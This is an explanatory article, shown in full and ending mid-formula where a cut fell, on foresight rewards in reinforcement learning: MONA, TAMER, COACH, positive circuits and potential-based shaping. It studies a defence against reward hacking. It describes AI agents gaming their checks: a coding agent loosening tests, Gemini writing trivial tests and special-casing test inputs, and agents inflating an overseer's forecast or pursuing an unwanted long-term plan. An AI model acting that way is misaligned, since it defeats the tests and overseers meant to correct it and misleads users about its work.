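# Foresight-based rewards: training agents on an overseer's predictions of future value

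## What a foresight reward is

A foresight reward is a reward for a single action, equal to an overseer's forecast of how much that action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a group or another model. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Ordinarily the agent learns from experience which actions help later: it carries out a long series of actions, and the training algorithm credits the early ones with rewards that arrived much later. With a foresight reward, the overseer judges an action before its results are known, and that judgment becomes the reward.

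Much of the recent interest comes from AI safety. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed foresight rewards as a way to train agents that take the long run into account but do not learn long-run plans that people cannot understand. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and "non-myopic approval" is their term for the foresight reward.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

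At each step the agent is in a state, s, which describes its situation, such as the position on a board or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, and the agent receives an immediate reward, r(s, a). The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, π.

The return from step t is the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

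Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. At γ = 0, the agent ignores all rewards after the present step and is "completely myopic".

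Three further quantities describe what the agent can expect:

- Value: V(s) = the expected return from state s if the agent follows π from there.
- Action value: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected V(s′). This is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards.
- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). This is how much better or worse the action is than what the agent would do on average in that state.

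A chess player who judges a position to be winning is estimating its value, and one who calls a move a blunder is estimating that its advantage is strongly negative. Both estimates depend on the policy, since a grandmaster is more likely than a beginner to win from the same position. Any forecast of later reward therefore assumes a continuation policy, which is a way of acting after the present step.

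### Short-sighted training and the MONA objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning is full-horizon optimization: it trains each action on all the reward that follows. In a given state it favours the action with the highest

r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′).

Myopic optimization trains each action only on the reward from its own step, so it favours the action with the highest r(s, a). This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

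Much useful work brings no immediate reward, which is a problem for myopic optimization. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that immediate reward mostly measures outcomes, so it is often zero at intermediate steps. An agent that learns from immediate reward alone has no incentive to gather information or write a plan, though it may do so anyway out of habits from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models produce coherent paragraphs even though they learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. But a designer who wants to steer the agent towards good preparation needs some signal that preparation is good, and under myopic optimization that signal has to be part of the reward itself.

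The MONA objective puts it there. In each state it favours the action with the highest

r(s, a) + f(s, a),

where f is the foresight reward. The new term stands where the expected value of the next state stood in the full-horizon formula. In ordinary training that value reflects rewards that the agent actually goes on to collect, whereas f is only what the overseer expects.

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report and has two options. It can patch the bug on a guess, for an immediate reward of 0.3 and a forecast from the overseer of 0.2 more later. Or it can first write a short script that reproduces the bug, for an immediate reward of 0 and a forecast of 0.8. Myopic training on immediate reward favors the patch, 0.3 against 0. The MONA objective favors the script, 0.8 against 0.5. If the forecasts are accurate and there is no discounting, full-horizon optimization also favors the script.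 But suppose the bug appears only on one customer's machine, and the script leads to just 0.4 of later reward. Full-horizon training then comes to favor the patch, 0.5 against 0.4, while MONA keeps rewarding the script until the overseer revises the forecast.

The overseer can forecast either the improvement in the agent's prospects, as in Farquhar and colleagues' main text, or the value of the next state, as in their proofs. For a myopic agent the choice makes no difference. Suppose the forecasts are accurate and the agent currently takes each option half the time, so that the value of the state is 0.65. Subtracting this from the action values, 0.5 for patching and 0.8 for reproducing the bug, gives advantages of −0.15 and +0.15, which leaves their order and the gap between them unchanged. With accurate forecasts of the next state's value, immediate reward plus foresight reward is exactly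 the action value, and the policy improvement theorem then guarantees an agent at least as good as the continuation policy.

### Reward hacks

A reward hack is behaviour that earns high measured reward but that the designer does not want. Some hacks need only one step, as when a chatbot flatters a user and the user rates the answer highly. Under the definition that Farquhar and colleagues use, a multi-step hack involves at least two steps, each of them necessary for the high return.

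As a third option, the coding agent might be able to loosen the project's tests so that almost any later patch will pass. It gets no reward for this now, and the overseer does not see it as progress on the bug.

| Action | Immediate reward | Overseer's forecast | Later reward actually collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduce the bug first | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loosen the tests | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

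Full-horizon optimization now picks the loosened tests, with a total of 1.0. MONA still picks the script, because loosening the tests scores only 0.1. This required only that the first step of the hack not look especially useful to the overseer, who did not have to detect the trick or even know that it was possible.

Farquhar and colleagues set up a similar situation for a real language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which was rewarded according to how many of those tests it passed. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. Under full-horizon training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Lindner gave Filan an example in which the task is to count something in a list, the test supplies an empty list and expects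 zero, and the program always returns zero. The model earned high measured reward but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA training used the same rewards but did not carry the program's reward back to the test-writing step. Models trained this way earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

Filan asked why the myopic agent did not write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the model had no initial tendency to write them and that myopic training did not encourage it to. He also thought that the scoring model probably favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and he said that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The scorer may therefore partly explain why the agent avoided trivial tests. MONA also did not remove single-step hacks. Models in this experiment sometimes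 wrote programs with a special case for each test, which the team discouraged by penalising long code.

### Why the foresight should come from an overseer

In a blog post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish "foresight-via-optimization" from "foresight-via-reward". In foresight-via-optimization, the ordinary kind, training reinforces any plan that raises the total reward, whether or not anyone could have explained beforehand why it would work. This is a strength if the reward measures exactly what the designer wants. Otherwise, a strange plan with a high score may be brilliant or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. In foresight-via-reward, training reinforces a step only to the extent that the overseer judged it promising in advance. The agent can still surprise the overseer with a new idea, provided that the overseer sees the point of it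 once the agent presents it.

The drawback is that the agent will not learn good plans that the overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both because of this drawback and because they thought the risks from AI systems were still limited. They meant it for later systems whose strategies people could no longer check.

The overseer can also make important mistakes. A MONA agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the present forecast, for instance by making an action look more promising than it is. Filan raised a related objection from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training. In the example, an overseer reads the first paragraph of a book that an AI system is writing, imagines the finished book, and gives the paragraph a high mark because the book will sell well.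 The overseer doesn't notice that the finished book would be propaganda for AI, and so rewards the first step of a long-term plan that nobody wants.

Filan thought the danger came from overseers who only partly understand what an agent is doing. An overseer who does not see that a step leads to high reward will not reward it, and one who sees both the high reward and the bad means will reject it. The hack gets through when the overseer foresees the good result but not how it comes about. Lindner agreed that this could happen, and thought it likely in prediction markets, where some traders may foresee a high score without caring where it comes from. He doubted that it would be common when people think through the consequences themselves. Neither had data on how common it would be, and much of the case for foresight rewards depends on the answer.

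### Who makes the forecast, and when

Farquhar and colleagues leave the source of the forecast open. Human foresight comes from people, who may rate each action quickly or study it for weeks. Because training can take place offline, the paper even allows for forecasting tournaments and whole research projects. Learned foresight comes from a foresight model, which is trained to output forecasts, for example by imitating human ones. It can score far more steps than people can, but it can also learn their mistakes. AI-generated foresight comes from a general language model prompted for a judgment. One example is the Gemini model that scored tests in the programming experiment, although the team used its score as a single overall reward, without separating the immediate part from the forecast.

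The forecast has to come before the outcome, whoever makes it. Hindsight feedback is a rating given after the overseer has seen the real or simulated results. These ratings are often better informed, since a rater who has watched some advice fail is less likely to praise it. But a successful reward hack also produces results that look good, so an overseer who sees every test pass may give the loosened tests a high mark. The later reward then influences the training of the first step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out ratings that depend on an action's actual results, as well as step scores that an algorithm works out backwards from final results. In the discussion under their blog post, one of the team allowed a small exception for agents that operate a computer, saying the overseer should probably see the screen that directly follows a click, because this seems safe and prevents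 many silly errors.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a foresight reward comes mainly from Paul Christiano's 2014 blog post *Approval directed agents*. Christiano imagined an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences, so his ratings are forecasts. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decision can be.

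He also saw that the size of the ratings matters, not just their order. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh can reserve high ratings for crossings that Arthur knows to be safe, or rate crossing a bridge that will collapse so low that even a 1% chance of collapse keeps Arthur from driving.

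Christiano's list of aids for Hugh included powerful computers, many assistants and "the benefit of hindsight". MONA keeps the assistants but not the hindsight. The idea reached Farquhar and colleagues partly through Jonathan Uesato, who worked on related training methods at DeepMind. Lindner told Filan that the ingredients were not new and that much of the early work went into clarifying terms. For example, some researchers had once used "process supervision" to mean much the same thing as MONA, but the term had come to mean rewarding individual steps in training that still maximizes the sum of those rewards. Farquhar and colleagues published their version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They also pointed to older research, not focused on reward hacking, in which people trained agents by giving feedback as the agents acted. Those researchers had already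 found that human feedback often contains foresight.

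## People rewarding a learning agent as it acts

An agent that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts at a task, which is too many if it is driving a real car. A person who understands the task can speed up learning by watching the agent and telling it how well it is doing. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method for this called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer must be able to judge the agent's behavior but doesn't need to know how to program.

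### How TAMER works

A TAMER agent receives no reward from the task itself. It learns only from a trainer with two keys, one for positive and one for negative feedback. The program repeats four steps:

1. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the last time step. If there were none, it learns nothing from that interval, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.
2. It estimates which recent action the trainer was responding to, allowing for reaction time.
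3. It adjusts a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's feedback for action a in state s. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the error, the actual feedback minus the predicted feedback.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in the new state.

The second step matters when the agent acts faster than a person can respond. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds and spread the credit for each press over earlier actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. In Mountain Car, one of their test tasks, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up the speed to reach the top. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the program treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before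 it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

TAMER optimizes myopically, with γ at 0, which Knox and Stone thought suited the way people judge. An ordinary learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led to a late reward, but an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects and responds within moments. In Mountain Car, for example, a good trainer praises the car for backing away from the goal to gain speed. The feedback therefore labels the action directly, and a model of that feedback serves as a foresight model trained on human foresight. Knox and Stone did not test whether trainers looked ahead, but relied on intuition and on how well the agents learned.

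The agents learned quickly. In Tetris, where each placement of a piece counted as one action, nine people practised for two runs and then trained an agent in a third. The agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. One learning algorithm that Knox and Stone used for comparison cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But a genetic algorithm, which had learned nothing in its first 500 games, cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000. Most of the human trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent's play further. The trainers' foresight helped the agents learn quickly but limited how well they came to play, although the simple linear model that predicted the feedback may also have held them back.

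### Why praise can keep an agent from its goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning, applied to human feedback, would train the agent on all the feedback it will receive. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), noticed that earlier researchers had tended to avoid this. Most had used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, lower than is usual with programmed rewards, and nobody had remarked on the pattern.

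Knox and Stone traced the problem to people's habit of giving more praise than criticism. Of 46 people who trained TAMER agents on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent usually performed worst.

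Suppose an agent is ten steps from its goal and the trainer gives 1 point for each step towards it. The agent could instead walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 points per step, because the trainer praises the part of the circle that leads towards the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode and all further reward. The two plans are worth:

- Going to the goal: 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ = (1 − γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)
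- Circling forever: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, circling is worth 50 points and going to the goal about 9.6. At γ = 0.9, going to the goal is worth more, 6.5 points against 5 for circling. The agent prefers circling once γ rises above about 0.93, and at γ = 1 no finite bonus for reaching the goal can outweigh endless praise. Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem.

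To test this, Knox and Stone used models of the feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers as reward functions, each for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. At γ = 1, all 19 agents ended with the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. They watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five went round in circuits. With every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it had learned to maximise its reward, but doing so no longer led it to perform the task well.

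The trainers had originally given this feedback to myopic agents, however, and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone (2014) ran four new user studies in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and again favoured myopic learning for tasks that end at a goal. Far-sighted learning gave better results when they turned these into continuing tasks, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off later reward. Their algorithm for this, VI-TAMER, updates its estimates for every state in the task. When they concentrated the updates on states near the agent, mostly positive feedback caused problems even in continuing tasks.

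Far-sighted learning is still attractive because it can teach an agent the goal as well as the route. An agent that has learned the goal can plan another route if someone blocks the usual one, while a myopic agent depends on the trainer's judgment of each step.

The habit of praising is also not universal. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019), one of the researchers trained TAMER agents in a small grid world, and between 75% and 82% of the feedback was negative. The trainer was a single expert, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary trainers, but it does show that the circuits come from how a person gives feedback and not from human feedback as such.

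### Encouragement and communication

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. They found that trainers sometimes rewarded the agent for an action they hoped it would take next. Suppose the agent has just put down a spoon by mistake, and the trainer presses the reward key to encourage it to pick up a bowl. A program that credits feedback to past actions will reinforce putting down the spoon.

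Unlike a foresight reward, this anticipatory feedback is about an action other than the one the agent has just chosen. One remedy is to give people a separate way to suggest actions. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that Thomaz and Breazeal's agent performed better when trainers could give advice as well as rewards.

Ho and colleagues reached a more general conclusion in their 2019 paper, *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. On this view, a trainer who praises a step is telling the learner something about the behaviour they want, not giving it points to accumulate. This would explain the positive circuits, because someone may say "good" at every correct turn without imagining that the learner will go back and repeat those turns to hear it more often.

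### COACH and feedback relative to the learner

Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so that the same action earns less praise later. People do give less feedback as training goes on, but that may be because they get tired. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) separated the two explanations with an experiment.

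The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. They told each participant beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog behaved according to its description for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that route.

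| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. They had all trained for the same length of time, so fatigue cannot explain the difference.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the learner's current policy. Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. If the dog nearly always crosses the green, the detour has an advantage of about 5 − 0 = +5. Once the dog nearly always takes the shortest route, the detour has an advantage of about 5 − 10 = −5. The shortest route has an advantage of about +10 at first, shrinking to 0 as the dog adopts it. A trainer can therefore praise a half-right action early on,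 criticise it later, and stop commenting once the learner reliably takes the best one.

The feedback does not match the advantage exactly. An action that a learner always takes has an advantage of zero, since it is neither better nor worse than usual, yet participants gave the alright dog a mean of −18.3 for doing what it had done before. They may have been comparing it with the best route, or punishing it for failing to improve. The experiment shows that the learner's past behaviour can change the sign of the feedback, but not that people calculate advantages.

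MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Where TAMER learns to predict feedback, COACH uses the feedback to change the policy directly. Its basic update is

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α for the size of the update and f for the trainer's feedback. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from gaining an advantage just because they receive feedback more often.

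By a standard theorem, this update improves the agent's expected return on average if the feedback equals the action value minus any quantity that depends only on the state. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), has this form. If trainers gave exact advantages, COACH would converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Trainers would need to know the agent's policy to do this, which in practice they can only estimate by watching the agent.

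The difference between COACH and TAMER was visible when training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. A co-author used COACH to teach it five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned three of the five and tended to forget earlier training.

In one test, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and then for moving forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the model had predicted, so the model lowered its predicted feedback for staying still. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action. The tests were informal and used one expert trainer, but this failure follows directly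 from how the two algorithms use the same feedback.

### Testing three kinds of feedback

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, asked which algorithms can work when nobody knows in advance what a trainer's feedback will mean. They considered three kinds of feedback. Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the step. Policy feedback is 1 if the trainer would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback compares the action with the learner's current policy.

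They also corrected a fault in COACH, which has no discounting of its own. Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 now. With a discount factor of γ, left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it can choose left even when γ is below 0.6. The corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of all the actions so far in the episode, and applies each new piece of feedback to the whole record.

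Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. In a 10-by-10 grid world, they compared it with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from immediate rewards.

| Feedback | E-COACH | Q-learning | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learns well | Learns well | Fails |
| Policy | Learns well | Learns well | Learns well |
| Advantage | Learns well | Learns well, but without a proof | Has difficulty |

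TAMER fails under reward feedback because it looks only at the immediate feedback for each action, and this feedback doesn't reflect the action's later consequences. E-COACH succeeds with the same feedback because it keeps a record of past actions, which lets later rewards reinforce earlier steps. Under advantage feedback, the later signals average out to zero, so in expectation only the feedback for the action itself counts.

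This flexibility has a drawback for anyone who wants a foresight reward as a safeguard. E-COACH is a form of full-horizon optimization, so if a trainer mistakenly rewards the last step of a reward hack, the mistake also reinforces the earlier steps that set up the hack. The comparison also used feedback computed from formulas, whereas real trainers may mix the three kinds of feedback or switch between them.

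### Mistaking advantage for reward

The same confusion can arise when people compare two pieces of behaviour instead of scoring one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two clips or responses, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. This method usually relies on the assumption that people prefer the clip in which the agent collected more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead prefer the clip with better decisions.

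Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips earn −2, yet almost anyone would prefer the first. The second leaves the agent four steps further from the goal than if it had gone the right way, so Knox and colleagues say it has a regret of 4. Regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a), compares an action with the best available one, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. It is 0 for the best action and negative for all others.

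If people judge by regret, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, but the program treats it as a reward. This does no harm if the fit is perfect, because the most reward an agent can collect from any state is then 0. Every state therefore has the same value, and the best action in each state is the same at any discount factor.

A real fit contains errors, and a constant offset in the scores is hard to avoid. The clips in each pair have the same length, so adding 0.1 to the score of every step would leave all the comparisons unchanged. If the best actions score 0.1 instead of 0, an agent without discounting can circle forever for unlimited reward, which is the positive circuits problem again. If they score −0.1, the agent will try to end the task as soon as possible, even when it ought to keep going. An agent that takes the action with the highest score in each state is unaffected,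 because the order of the actions stays the same.

Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the fitted function in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, with simulated preferences. The mistake was usually harmless, since performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict which use would do better from whether the best available loop earned positive or negative reward and whether the task ought to end.

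Knox and colleagues also applied the argument to language models such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, training maximises the score of each response separately, as if the conversation ended there. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0, which they call an unexplained choice if the score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, the choice is reasonable, because the people who compared the responses had already considered where each would lead. RLHF would then have been using a kind of foresight reward without its designers intending it. However, this is a reinterpretation of existing methods, and Knox and colleagues did not measure how far ahead the raters were thinking.

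### When the signal can serve as a forecast

Recent work mostly no longer treats human feedback as an ordinary reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that any signal defined relative to the learner's current competence, whether or not it comes from a person, is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise, a method that treats each piece of feedback as a vote on whether an action is right. If a trainer is right 80% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by 4 and each rejection divides them by 4, so two more approvals than rejections turn even odds into 16 to 1. Such votes can guide the agent, but they contain no estimate of how much the action will help.

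A trainer's key press seems to measure how good an action is, including its expected consequences, relative to what the trainer had come to expect from that learner. This is enough to rank the actions in a single state at a single stage of training, which is all a myopic agent needs, but not to give a lasting forecast of value. If a program pools feedback from all of training, it may combine early praise for the dog's detour with later silence about the shortest route and conclude that the detour is better. Giving more weight to recent feedback helps, as long as trainers know how the agent currently behaves. But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether people can tell if their feedback has improved an agent.

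Human feedback also does not fit directly into the MONA objective, because a trainer who judges an action as a whole has probably already counted its immediate reward. In the earlier bug-fixing example, such a trainer would give the patch 0.5 and the script 0.8. If the program then adds the patch's immediate reward of 0.3 again, both actions total 0.8 and the agent has no reason to prefer the script. The designer has to ask trainers to rate only the later benefit or, as in TAMER, leave out the task's own reward.

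## Progress rewards, potential-based shaping and the bicycle that rode in circles

Before Knox and Stone found positive circuits in human praise, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had found one with a programmed reward. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A reward given only on arrival would leave an untrained agent with almost nothing to learn from, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

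Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner. The bicycle that rode in circles became the standard warning about it because the added reward seemed sensible but changed which behaviour earned the most reward.

### The potential-based remedy

Ng, Harada and Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Each step then earns its usual reward plus

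γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back.

Suppose a cyclist can ride back and forth between two places, A and B, with B nearer the goal. Let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 1.

| Move | Bonus for approaching | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Whole lap | 1 | 0 |

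An agent that makes a hundred laps earns 100 points with the simple bonus but nothing with the potential-based term. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the move to B earns 0.9 and the move back earns −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later, so each lap still adds up to zero.

Penalizing the agent for every move does not reliably solve the problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) gives an example in which the agent loses 1 point per move, earns 100 for reaching the goal and earns a bonus of 3 for each forward move. One step forward and one step back earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so repeating the pair enough times earns more than reaching the goal. If the agent also loses 3 points for each backward move, it loses 2 points on each pair, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

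### Why the best policy stays the same

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first three are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), and so on down the line. After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes the agent's return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. If the episode never ends but γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the result is the same because γᵀ shrinks to zero.

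Shaping changes each action value from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values of any policy, not only the optimal one. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best therefore still falls 2 points short after shaping.

All of this follows from the form of the added term, so Φ doesn't have to be accurate. A designer could give a ditch the highest potential and the agent would still eventually learn to avoid it, though learning might take longer. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the optimal policies whatever the rules of the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

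A good potential speeds up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this in a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that an agent would need about 1/0.8 moves per square, so they gave a square 8 steps from the goal a potential of −10. Agents learned faster with this potential than without it, and a potential half as large also sped up learning.

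The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V\*(s), which is the expected return from s under the best policy. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average,

r(s, a) + γ × expected V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

which is the optimal advantage from the previous section, so the agent no longer needs to look beyond the present step.

### How shaping differs from a foresight reward

Farquhar and colleagues call non-myopic approval "a kind of reward shaping", and its formula is close to that of potential-based shaping. Suppose an overseer estimates the value of each state as Φ(s), and the foresight reward is γ times the expected Φ(s′). The shaping term is, on average, this reward minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, both rank the actions in a state the same way.

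They have different effects because training uses them differently. The table below continues the example of the coding agent that can patch a bug on a guess, reproduce it first or loosen the tests. The potential of the state after each action is the overseer's earlier forecast for that action, and the starting state has a potential of 0.5. There is no discounting, the agent collects all later reward in one further step, and the final potential is zero.

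| Action | Shaped reward, first step | Shaped reward, second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 0 |
| Reproduce the bug first | 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.3 |
| Loosen the tests | 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.5 |

Full-horizon optimization maximizes the total reward, so it leads to the loosened tests. The overseer's low forecast took 0.4 points from that plan at the first step, but the second step added back more than that because the actual reward was much higher than the forecast. Shaping preserves every optimum, including one that is a reward hack. Under myopic optimization, only the first step's reward counts, and the script that reproduces the bug scores higher there.

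In full-horizon training, the forecast affects how quickly the agent learns but not which policy is optimal. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of its action values, and *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) restates the proof. The forecast is therefore a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. Myopic training has no such correction, so the forecast determines the policy.

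Myopic training also prevents the loop, as it did with human praise. At B, the agent doesn't count the bonus it could earn by approaching B again, so it has nothing to gain by riding back to A. Even the simple bonus for approaching, which led the full-horizon cyclist to ride in circles, would steer a myopic one in the right direction.

However, it might not keep the cyclist upright. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly left so that the bicycle leans into the turn. A reward for heading towards the goal penalises that movement, and a myopic agent ignores any later reward that would offset the penalty. The overseer has to know that the movement helps and account for its benefit in the forecast.

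A foresight reward can leave out Φ(s), but this becomes dangerous if someone later switches to full-horizon training. In the loop, a foresight reward equal to the value of the next state gives 1 for arriving at B and 0 for arriving at A, so the agent gets 1 point per lap, the same as the bonus that sent the bicycle in circles.

### Two discount factors

Myopic training sets γ to 0, and γ also appears inside the potential-based term. If the designer sets both to 0, the term becomes

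0 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = −Φ(s).

The addition no longer depends on the next state, so it is the same for every action in a state and doesn't help the agent choose between them. In the bug-fixing example, each action would lose 0.5 points, and the agent would patch at once to get the immediate reward of 0.3.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the shaping term and the return use the same discount factor. MONA deliberately breaks this condition by discounting actual later rewards to zero while keeping the forecast of them at full weight. This mismatch lets the forecast change the agent's behaviour.

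### Advice about actions

A potential over states can express that one place is better than another, but much advice is about what to do. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) therefore extended the method to potentials that depend on both the state and the action. In their look-ahead advice, the added reward is

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

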